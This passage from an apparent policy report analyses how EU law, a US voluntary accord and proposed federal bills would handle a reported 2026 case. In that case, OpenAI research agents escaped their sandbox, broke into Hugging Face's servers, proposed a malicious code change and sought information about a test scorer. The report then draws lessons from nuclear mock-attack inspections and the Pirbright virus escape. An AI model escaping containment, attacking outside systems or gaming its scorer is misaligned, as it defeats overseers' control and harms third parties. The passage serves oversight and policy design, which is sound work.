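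These powers are for evaluating models, but a containment failure may be due to a badly designed network. Access to the hosting computers would help if it included the sandbox and the services connected to it. Before it requests access, the Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal testing and safeguards. For many containment questions, that dialogue and the written requests may be more useful than an evaluation.

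The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls, and that an official admitted this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), in which the German trade site etailment summarizes a Heise report.

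### What the Commission has asked since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how the companies monitor models after release. Separate requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright.

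On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Commission's panel of scientific advisers that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This comes close to asking companies to claim that their models are contained. A company that answers yes makes a specific claim to an authority and risks a fine if that claim is incorrect or misleading.

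The first requests were "simple" ones. Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine the company for failing to reply. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered and her staff were analysing the replies.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

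In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Soares reports that the Commission had admitted in September that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about its agents' use of RubyGems in May. Like California, the AI Office therefore depends largely on developers to notice and report their own failures.

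Virkkunen said investigations were possible, but the Commission had apparently not opened formal proceedings against either company by late November. An open letter described by Uuk urged EU leaders to make full use of the Act's powers, including evaluations, market removal and fines. Its signatories also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, since the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves.

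### Does the Act cover a model that was never released?

The Commission argues that the Act can apply even to OpenAI's unreleased research model, but the text is ambiguous at best.

| Text | What it suggests | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market | Not covered | Breaking into another company's servers is no longer just testing |
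| Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model | Not covered | The research version may share its initial training with a model already on sale |
| Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions | Covered | The Act describes such testing as a deliberate trial of a system's intended use, and nobody planned this attack |
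| Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" | Covered | The duty applies only to models that meet the Act's definition |
| Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties | Covered | Recitals guide interpretation but can't override the articles, and this one also repeats the research exemption |

The Commission told Soares that the duty to reduce risks applies across a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. This makes sense for a model that later goes on sale, because a developer that ignored security until release day could have lost the weights months earlier. It is less persuasive for a prototype that the developer never releases.

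Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, where the attack reportedly affected customers in the EU. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, disagrees. He says that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say the current rules don't cover the testing phase.

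Scannell has the better argument about a model that stays in the laboratory. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but the rules on who must comply contain no exception for escaped models. The official's reading would also delay the law's application. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, but the Commission might have had to wait until they affected someone in Europe before it could require a better sandbox. Even then, restricting the model's market access would have achieved little, because the research model was not on the market.

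The Commission has a stronger case if it focuses on the models OpenAI sells in Europe, because the Act clearly requires OpenAI to protect those models and their infrastructure. If the agents that broke into OpenAI's network in July could have reached the weights of a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had failed to protect that model, whether or not the Act covers the prototype that got in. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the agents could have reached those weights, but the Commission can ask it.

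The dates may cause another difficulty. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). But the attack on Hugging Face took place three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine anyone, so OpenAI could object that a fine would be retroactive. The escape on 20 September came after the Commission gained that power, but it isn't known to have affected anyone in Europe.

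## The White House accord and the federal bills

The European Commission can demand a developer's model and test it, but no federal law gives an American agency that power. In September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary agreement with six technology companies. Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but none had become law by early December.

### What the six companies promised

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump told federal agencies that day to use for AI.) According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised to have:

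- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of its board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

The controls should also keep models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways. Because the controls apply during training, the promise covers prototypes that SB 53 may not, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

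But the accord doesn't specify how good the controls must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies themselves will meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor reports to the board committee, and accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish the report or show it to the government. Some committees may also be less independent than others. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who displease him.

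*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignores the accord therefore faces no penalty under it, but may displease a president whose government is a large customer. According to the text, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

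### An auditor by 31 December

Five days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of public companies, so he knows about audits. But the Force's stated task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from iDNES.cz. That could make its officials reluctant to press a leading company over a bad audit.

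On 3 December members of the Force met the signatories and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then it should also announce how it will introduce its internal controls. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time may start before there are standards to audit against.

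The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January, so missing that date wouldn't clearly break a promise. The promise to hire an auditor is much easier to check, but none of the six appears to have named one by the time of the meeting.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord requires. In September both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. When he made his pledge, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a controlled slowdown of AI development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

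An embedded evaluator could have been useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff traced an alert to their own agents and let the test continue. An annual auditor would have found that decision in the logs months later, if at all. But an embedded evaluator can't stop a test unless the company has agreed in advance to allow it, and the company can revoke the evaluator's access to the building.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has yet given anyone the continuing access it promised. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, but that was a temporary project.

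### When a voluntary promise binds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is when a pause would have hurt the company most.

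Probably no one could have held Anthropic to the promise. Someone alleging deception would have to show that the company never meant to keep it or continued to advertise it after dropping it, but Anthropic announced the change openly.

The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes gone further in privacy cases. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, an education company, of applying a weakened privacy policy to information customers had already provided. Those customers had shared their information because of the old promise and couldn't take it back. An employee or investor who chose Anthropic because of the pause commitment might make a similar argument, but they would have difficulty claiming that the promise was permanent, because the policy allowed Anthropic's board to amend it.

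SB 53, in force since January, would not have prevented the change either, because it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

A customer whose contract included the pause commitment would have had a stronger claim. Statements to investors also carry more legal weight than a policy on a website, because American securities law punishes materially false statements in a share prospectus. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus. Any description of its safeguards there would also need to be accurate.

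A company can usually withdraw a promise about what it will do, but it is harder to escape liability for a false statement about its current practices. A signatory to the accord doesn't break the law by failing to hire an auditor. However, if it announces an "independent" auditor in which it secretly holds a stake, the trade commission or a state attorney general could bring a deception claim against it.

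### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These requirements would prevent a developer from complying by promising very little, as it can under SB 53.

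The duties increase with the developer's size. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would have access to any records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result.

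A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its protections were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The organisation would report at least every six months. The developer could redact the public version, but the government could read the original. The under secretary and the developer would receive each report at the same time, whereas OpenAI saw METR's drafts for weeks and commented on their tone.

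The standard for "adequate" is a weak point. A developer would meet it if its model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Experts would have to estimate both, so two of them could disagree even more than the hypothetical experts in *LabMD* disagreed about "reasonable" security.

The bill would also protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Few firms might take the work without some legal protection. The bill partly makes up for the weaker threat of lawsuits by letting the under secretary revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

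The US attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million. State attorneys general could also sue if they signed up to receive the reports, but not over violations that the US attorney general was already pursuing in court.

In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including one still in development. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary renewed it (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The developer could demand a hearing and then go to a federal court in Washington.

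OpenAI said on 15 September that it supported "parts of" the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI could support audits and still oppose the daily fines or the emergency orders.

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committees by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law, developers would have at least a year before their first audits.

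### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, says the bill would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

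Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't affect their independence. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to warn the department.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

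The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for its emergency orders but lets the commerce secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's approach, officials would have to gather their evidence and persuade a judge first, which better protects a company against a mistaken or politically motivated shutdown. It is also slower, and the model would keep running in the meantime.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast reports that a company defying an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

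| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | None reported |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Not reported | 15 days |
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Homeland Security |
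| Status in early December 2026 | In committee; sponsors revising it | Private draft | In committee |

### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The breach fell far below the harm threshold in Anthropic's draft. It didn't kill or injure anyone. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, so the damage would have had to average more than $24 million per machine to exceed $1 billion. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed AI incidents has caused harm on that scale.

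But the draft is about the risk of such harm, so Commerce could have argued that the attack might have become much worse. Many companies download software and models from Hugging Face, and one agent had proposed a malicious change to its code. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which spread through tampered accounting software, did an estimated $10 billion in damage. A billion-dollar loss was conceivable, but a judge would probably have wanted evidence that it was likely, and most of the agents seem to have been looking for information about a test scorer.

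The warning would also have come too late, because OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until a week after it ended. An evaluator who read the 27 June alert would have known that agents had taken over an internal service, but that is hard to describe as an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Supporters of the threshold could reply that a power to halt models should be reserved for catastrophes, while evaluations and incident reports deal with smaller failures. That is reasonable if the reporting duty has a much lower threshold.

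The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents. Its list of incidents resembles California's, but it includes any "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have counted, and the Medicare breach probably would have too. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might dispute whether the phrase covers an agent that merely reached the internet. If it does, OpenAI would have had to tell the government about the May escapes by around 29 May, six weeks before the attack.

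The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the breach, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had never released the model involved. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach occurred while OpenAI was testing the model.

An older Senate bill would have had a similar gap. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing of powerful models before they go on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under it, a developer might never have to submit a prototype that it didn't intend to sell.

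### What would happen to state laws

Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on the same subjects, and Trahan's summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among the bill's targets. Both proposals would affect Illinois' annual audits. But the FRONTIER Act would not override general laws, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI.

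Rep. Obernolte's office argues that a single standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

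Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. This seems a better basis for a national rule because it would give companies more consistency without first weakening anyone's protection.

Trahan moved in that direction on 19 November, when she released a new outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared ten days later. Lieu is drafting an audit and disclosure bill that would also let states go further.

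### Are the developers writing their own rules?

The largest developers have had early access to these discussions. In August the White House met with them to discuss rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about being left out.

Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". He points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the companies face cheaper competitors, including Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Kristy Loke of King's College London finds the timing of the companies' calls for a slowdown suspicious. Both accept that the companies' safety concerns are at least partly genuine.

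Anthropic answers that it has argued for these policies openly since June and that they are "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". It could add that its proposed rules would apply only to large developers, so they wouldn't directly burden a small competitor.

That is a fairly good reply to the charge that Anthropic wants to keep rivals out, but a worse one to the charge that it wants lenient rules for itself. Under its draft, developers could pay their evaluators, only one federal department could seek to halt a model, and some stricter state duties would disappear. Each provision may be defensible, but they all favour a company in Anthropic's position. Its proposal for compulsory outside evaluation, which California law still doesn't require, does not favour such a company.

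### Inquiries in the next Congress

Hawley's September inquiry began with questions to OpenAI, which a company can answer briefly or evasively. A congressional committee can also subpoena documents and testimony. Democrats will take over the committees in January, and their incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to Lau and colleagues. Senator Markey suggested there would be many subpoenas, joking that someone would need to "plant new forests" to supply the paper.

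Democrats haven't settled who would lead these investigations. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' powers. Congress could use subpoenas to get the alert logs that OpenAI withheld from Representative Casar, but it would have to pass a law to make any developer change how it runs its tests.

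## Security inspections and mock attacks at US nuclear plants

In 2005, Congress passed a law requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear power plants, to test the plants' guards with a mock attack at least once every three years. The NRC began running such exercises in 1991, but no law required them, and it cancelled them in 1998 after many plants did badly.

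### The attackers a plant must be able to stop

A company can't operate a nuclear plant until the NRC has approved its security plan. The plan must show how the guards would stop the attackers described in an NRC document called the design basis threat, which specifies their number, training, weapons and tactics. The public version describes several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and an insider who may actively help them. The NRC keeps the details secret so that real attackers can't plan around them.

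The description also limits what the owner has to prepare for by leaving out attacks from the air. A separate rule from 1967 excludes attacks by an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials say that rule was written with a Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind. Private guards can't be expected to fight an army, but someone has to decide which attacks they are responsible for stopping.

Plant owners influenced the NRC when it revised the threat that plants must defend against after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the NRC's analysts dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The industry considered some of them too expensive to defend against. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could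 plausibly use. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had made their changes because of further analysis, but the intelligence itself had not changed. A plant that passes its test may therefore be prepared only for attacks that its owner can afford to defend against.

### How plants did in the 1990s

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined the reports of 80 evaluations between 1991 and 2001, each of which included several exercises. The attackers won at least one exercise in 29 of the 80 evaluations. They did so in 10 of the 45 evaluations (22 per cent) for which plants had strengthened their defences, and in 19 of the 35 (54 per cent) for which the reports recorded only the usual defences.

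Even the second figure may overstate how well the plants performed. An NRC official told GAO that plants used more guards than their security plans required in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, though the reports mentioned extra guards only 11 times. Some of the 35 plants probably lost even with extra guards.

The mock attackers were mostly off-duty guards and plant managers with rubber guns, and the plants had up to 12 months' notice. The official in charge said the NRC left out some of the attackers' permitted capabilities because too many plants would have failed, which might have ended the programme. Plants could also remove their security improvements after a test, since the NRC could hold them only to their written plans. The Energy Department, which tested its own nuclear sites, made such improvements permanent.

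Lyman (2026), a critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, and that the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the exercises. By his account, the NRC did so that summer, David Orrik, who led the exercises, filed a formal dissent with colleagues' support, and the dissenters went to the press. On 10 November the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, reinstated the programme, starting with the 11 sites it had never tested (NRC (1998)).

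The industry then proposed that plants test themselves while the NRC watched. Orrik objected again, but in July 2001 the NRC announced a one-year trial of self-testing as a possible replacement for its own exercises (NRC 2001).

### From advice to orders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC suspended its mock-attack exercises and annual security inspections while it redesigned them. On 6 October it advised plants to consider adding guards and to be careful with temporary workers. In February 2002 it turned much of this advice into an order, with a deadline at the end of August. In April 2003 it issued a tougher design basis threat and ordered plants to limit guards' working hours and train them better. The industry said that by 2006 it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since the attacks.

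The NRC could act this quickly because it already had power over the plants' licences, whereas the attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 had no such licence to suspend.

The NRC was less strict about the failures its inspectors found. At one plant, an inspector saw a guard sleep for more than half an hour. The NRC recorded a "non-cited violation", which required no written reply from the owner and usually no further check. It reasoned that nobody had attacked the plant while the guard slept and that inspectors hadn't found guards asleep there more than twice in the past year. GAO counted 72 non-cited security violations in 2000 and 2001, and no cited ones. The NRC replied that these issues were relatively minor, and it complained to Congress that GAO's audit misrepresented security at the plants (NRC, 2003).

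Congress made the exercises mandatory two years later. Edward Markey, who now wants a board to investigate AI incidents, pushed for the provision when he was a congressman. The law requires the NRC to simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable and to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the result.

### One exercise, step by step

NRC describes how its exercises worked in the years up to 2026, and GAO watched three of the early ones. A typical exercise went as follows:

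1. The NRC told the plant 8 to 12 weeks ahead. The plant needed this time to arrange two sets of guards, one to take part and one to protect the plant in the meantime.
2. Inspectors spent a week on site, studied the defences, rehearsed attacks on a model and wrote the scenarios.
3. The attackers practised for two weeks. During this time the plant could object that a scenario was unrealistic or went beyond the design basis threat.
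4. The attackers tried to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment they would have to destroy to release radiation. Both sides fired blanks, and lasers recorded the hits.
5. Inspectors called the defence "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". It was ineffective if the attackers destroyed the whole target set, and indeterminate if something such as poor refereeing had spoiled the test.
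6. If inspectors found a serious weakness, they stayed until the plant had fixed it or taken temporary measures. They could also require a second exercise.

At one plant, the attackers got past the inner fence in all three mock attacks. They reached their targets in two, although problems with the lasers and referees made it unclear whether the guards had already "shot" them. In both of those attacks, guards left their outer posts once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat specified, so a hole in the fence went unguarded. The owner installed more equipment before the inspectors left, spent $37 million on security over the next six months, and passed a second exercise.

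Those guards had evidently learned from a written description of the enemy when to stop looking. Information about the mock attacks could also leak. At another exercise, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have shown the guards which equipment the attackers would target.

### Attackers from a company that guards the plants

In 2004 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often be testing their own colleagues. The company could lose a contract if the guards were defeated. Earlier that year the Energy Department's inspector general had reported that Wackenhut guards at a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen details of a mock attack in advance.

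The NRC responded by keeping the attackers separate from the plant's guards and setting standards for the attackers' training and fitness. NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* adds that military advisers independently assess the attackers' performance. These checks make it harder for attackers to lose on purpose, and a trained team is much better than off-duty guards. But the industry still manages the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute runs one team, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, run the other.

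### Peach Bottom and the inspectors on site

In March 2007 the NRC received a warning that guards were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. It passed the warning to the owner, Exelon, which reported that it had found no evidence, and the NRC did not pursue the matter. Kerry Beal, a guard employed by the security contractor Wackenhut, filmed his colleagues asleep in the "ready room", where they should have been waiting for an alarm. WCBS, a New York television station, obtained the video and contacted the NRC in September. The NRC then sent inspectors. Exelon dismissed Wackenhut and took over the guarding, and the NRC later proposed a fine of $65,000.

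The warning was much like the hypothetical complaint that nobody reads an AI developer's alerts at night. The NRC had all the power it needed to check the warning itself, but it asked the company instead. An authority that receives such a complaint about an AI developer should therefore get the alert logs itself before it accepts the developer's answer.

The NRC even had staff at Peach Bottom. It keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*. They work at the plant permanently, and NRC rules entitle them to go wherever regular employees can. A plant owner can't send them home the way an AI developer can send home an embedded evaluator. But resident inspectors deal mainly with reactor safety and are not security specialists, and those at Peach Bottom had not caught the sleeping guards.

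The NRC can suspend a licence or order a plant to shut down. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. A closed plant earns nothing, so owners have a strong reason to fix a weakness while the inspectors are still there. But the threat works only if owners believe the NRC might carry it out, and a $65,000 fine for sleeping guards suggested that the agency took security less seriously than reactor operation.

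### Returning the tests to the plants

In February 2026 the NRC's executive director proposed changes to the mock attack exercises, after President Trump ordered the burden of regulation reduced. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, suggested letting plants write more of the scenarios and dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". He argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset, and that artificial conditions could distort the result. The NRC would also stop issuing a finding solely because a plant lost an exercise. This would make little difference to plants, because the NRC already rated such findings as having very low safety significance.

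In April, the commissioners went further and decided that after the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, the NRC will only observe an exercise that the plant runs (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The staff had recommended two exercises per inspection (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the agency in 2025 to stop leading the exercises.

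| | 1991–2001 | 2004–2025 | After the current cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About every eight years | Every three years | At least every three years, by statute |
| Who runs the test | The NRC | The NRC | The plant, while the NRC observes |
| Attackers | Mostly guards and plant managers | Trained teams managed by the industry | Not yet settled |

The new arrangement is close to the one the NRC was about to try in 2001. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says its changes preserve the basic goals of security inspections while using about half the resources. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the future exercises to professional wrestling. Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious". The statute says that the NRC "shall conduct" evaluations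 that include mock attacks, and a court might have to decide whether watching a mock attack meets that requirement.

The critics' best evidence comes from the NRC itself. The agency lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest (independent attackers, standard laser equipment, and scenarios written by the NRC) and acknowledges that it uses none of them when it observes a plant's own exercise. It also says that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't see in the written plans. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year.

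Plants have performed better since the 1990s, which is a reason to inspect them less often but a weak reason to let them choose their own test. Congress set how often the mock attacks must happen but left most of their design to the agency, which made it easier for a later commission to weaken them. A law on AI containment tests should specify who runs the tests as well as how often they happen.

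In June, the NRC (2026) proposed a wider revision of its security rules. Lyman objects that, under one change, an attack causing a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would no longer count as sabotage, because the expected radiation doses to the public would be within acceptable limits.

### A mock attack on a sandbox

An AI licence could borrow the design basis threat by describing the agent that a sandbox must contain, rather than just requiring "adequate" isolation. That agent might be able to find an unknown software flaw, share what it learns with hundreds of other agents, and use any password it discovers. OpenAI's agents did all of this in 2026. Nuclear plants already have to plan for an insider, which is a useful precedent because an AI agent starts inside the developer's systems.

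Inspectors could then play the agent, trying to leave the sandbox and timing how long the staff on call took to stop the run. METR and Redwood Research's attacks on OpenAI's monitoring were similar, but no licence depended on the result. The nuclear exercises also suggest that the developer should face the test with its usual staff and settings, that it should have to keep any improvement it makes beforehand, and that the testers shouldn't work for a company that sells security to the developer.

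Nuclear plants need notice of a mock attack because they must keep armed guards on duty during the exercise, but a test of an AI developer could start at three in the morning with only a few senior staff informed.

The description of the agent would go out of date much faster than the nuclear design basis threat, which the NRC issued in only three versions between 1977 and 2003. A new AI model may find a way out that its predecessor missed a few months earlier. The authority would therefore have to review the description whenever a developer trained a much more capable model.

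It is also harder to define what counts as success for the AI agent. Nuclear engineers know which equipment attackers would have to destroy to cause a meltdown, but nobody has a comparable list of targets for AI. The safest rule would be to count any unauthorised exit as a containment failure, even if it did no harm.

Another difficulty is that a developer can build a new sandbox in an afternoon and run thousands at once, whereas the United States had 65 nuclear plant sites in 2006, all in fixed locations. A licence would therefore have to cover how the company builds and monitors its sandboxes, rather than each sandbox individually, and inspectors would choose which ones to attack.

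## The 2007 foot-and-mouth escape at Pirbright

In the summer of 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the laboratories at Pirbright, in Surrey, England, and reached nearby farms. The laboratories were licensed and regularly inspected, but these safeguards achieve little if inspectors never test the containment barriers. The virus causes painful blisters in cattle, sheep and pigs, and it spreads quickly. An outbreak in 2001 had cost the country about £8 billion.

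Two organisations on the site handled most of the virus. The Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, studied it and diagnosed suspected cases, while Merial, a private company, grew it in 6,000-litre tanks to make vaccine. Their waste went through the same drains, which were old.

### How the virus probably got out

On 3 August, tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle about 4.5 kilometres from the Pirbright site. By the next day scientists had identified the strain as one from a 1967 outbreak. The virus mutates so quickly that a strain circulating among animals would have changed a lot in forty years. This one had hardly changed, so it almost certainly came from a laboratory's frozen stock, and Pirbright was the only place in Britain known to keep it.

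It was harder to tell which of the two organisations had released the virus. The institute was both a possible source and the country's expert laboratory for this virus, so the investigators hid the samples' identities and had a Danish laboratory repeat the genetic analysis. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) reported that the farm's virus differed from Merial's at five of about 7,600 genetic letters and from the institute's at six. A gap of one letter is too small to settle the question. The quantities point more strongly to Merial. In the two weeks when the cattle probably caught the disease, the institute used about 12 millilitres of the strain and Merial grew 12,000 litres, a million times as much.

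Merial treated its waste with citric acid, but nobody had checked how well the acid worked on the thick cell debris left over from vaccine production. Spratt's figures suggest how much virus could have survived:

1. Merial's two batches contained about 1.2 × 10^14 infectious units.
2. The company's site director thought that perhaps 10 per cent stayed in the debris, or 1.2 × 10^13 units.
3. Even if the acid destroyed 99.99 per cent of that, more than a billion units would have entered the drains.

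In experiments, 12.5 units of this strain were enough to infect half the cattle that breathed them in.

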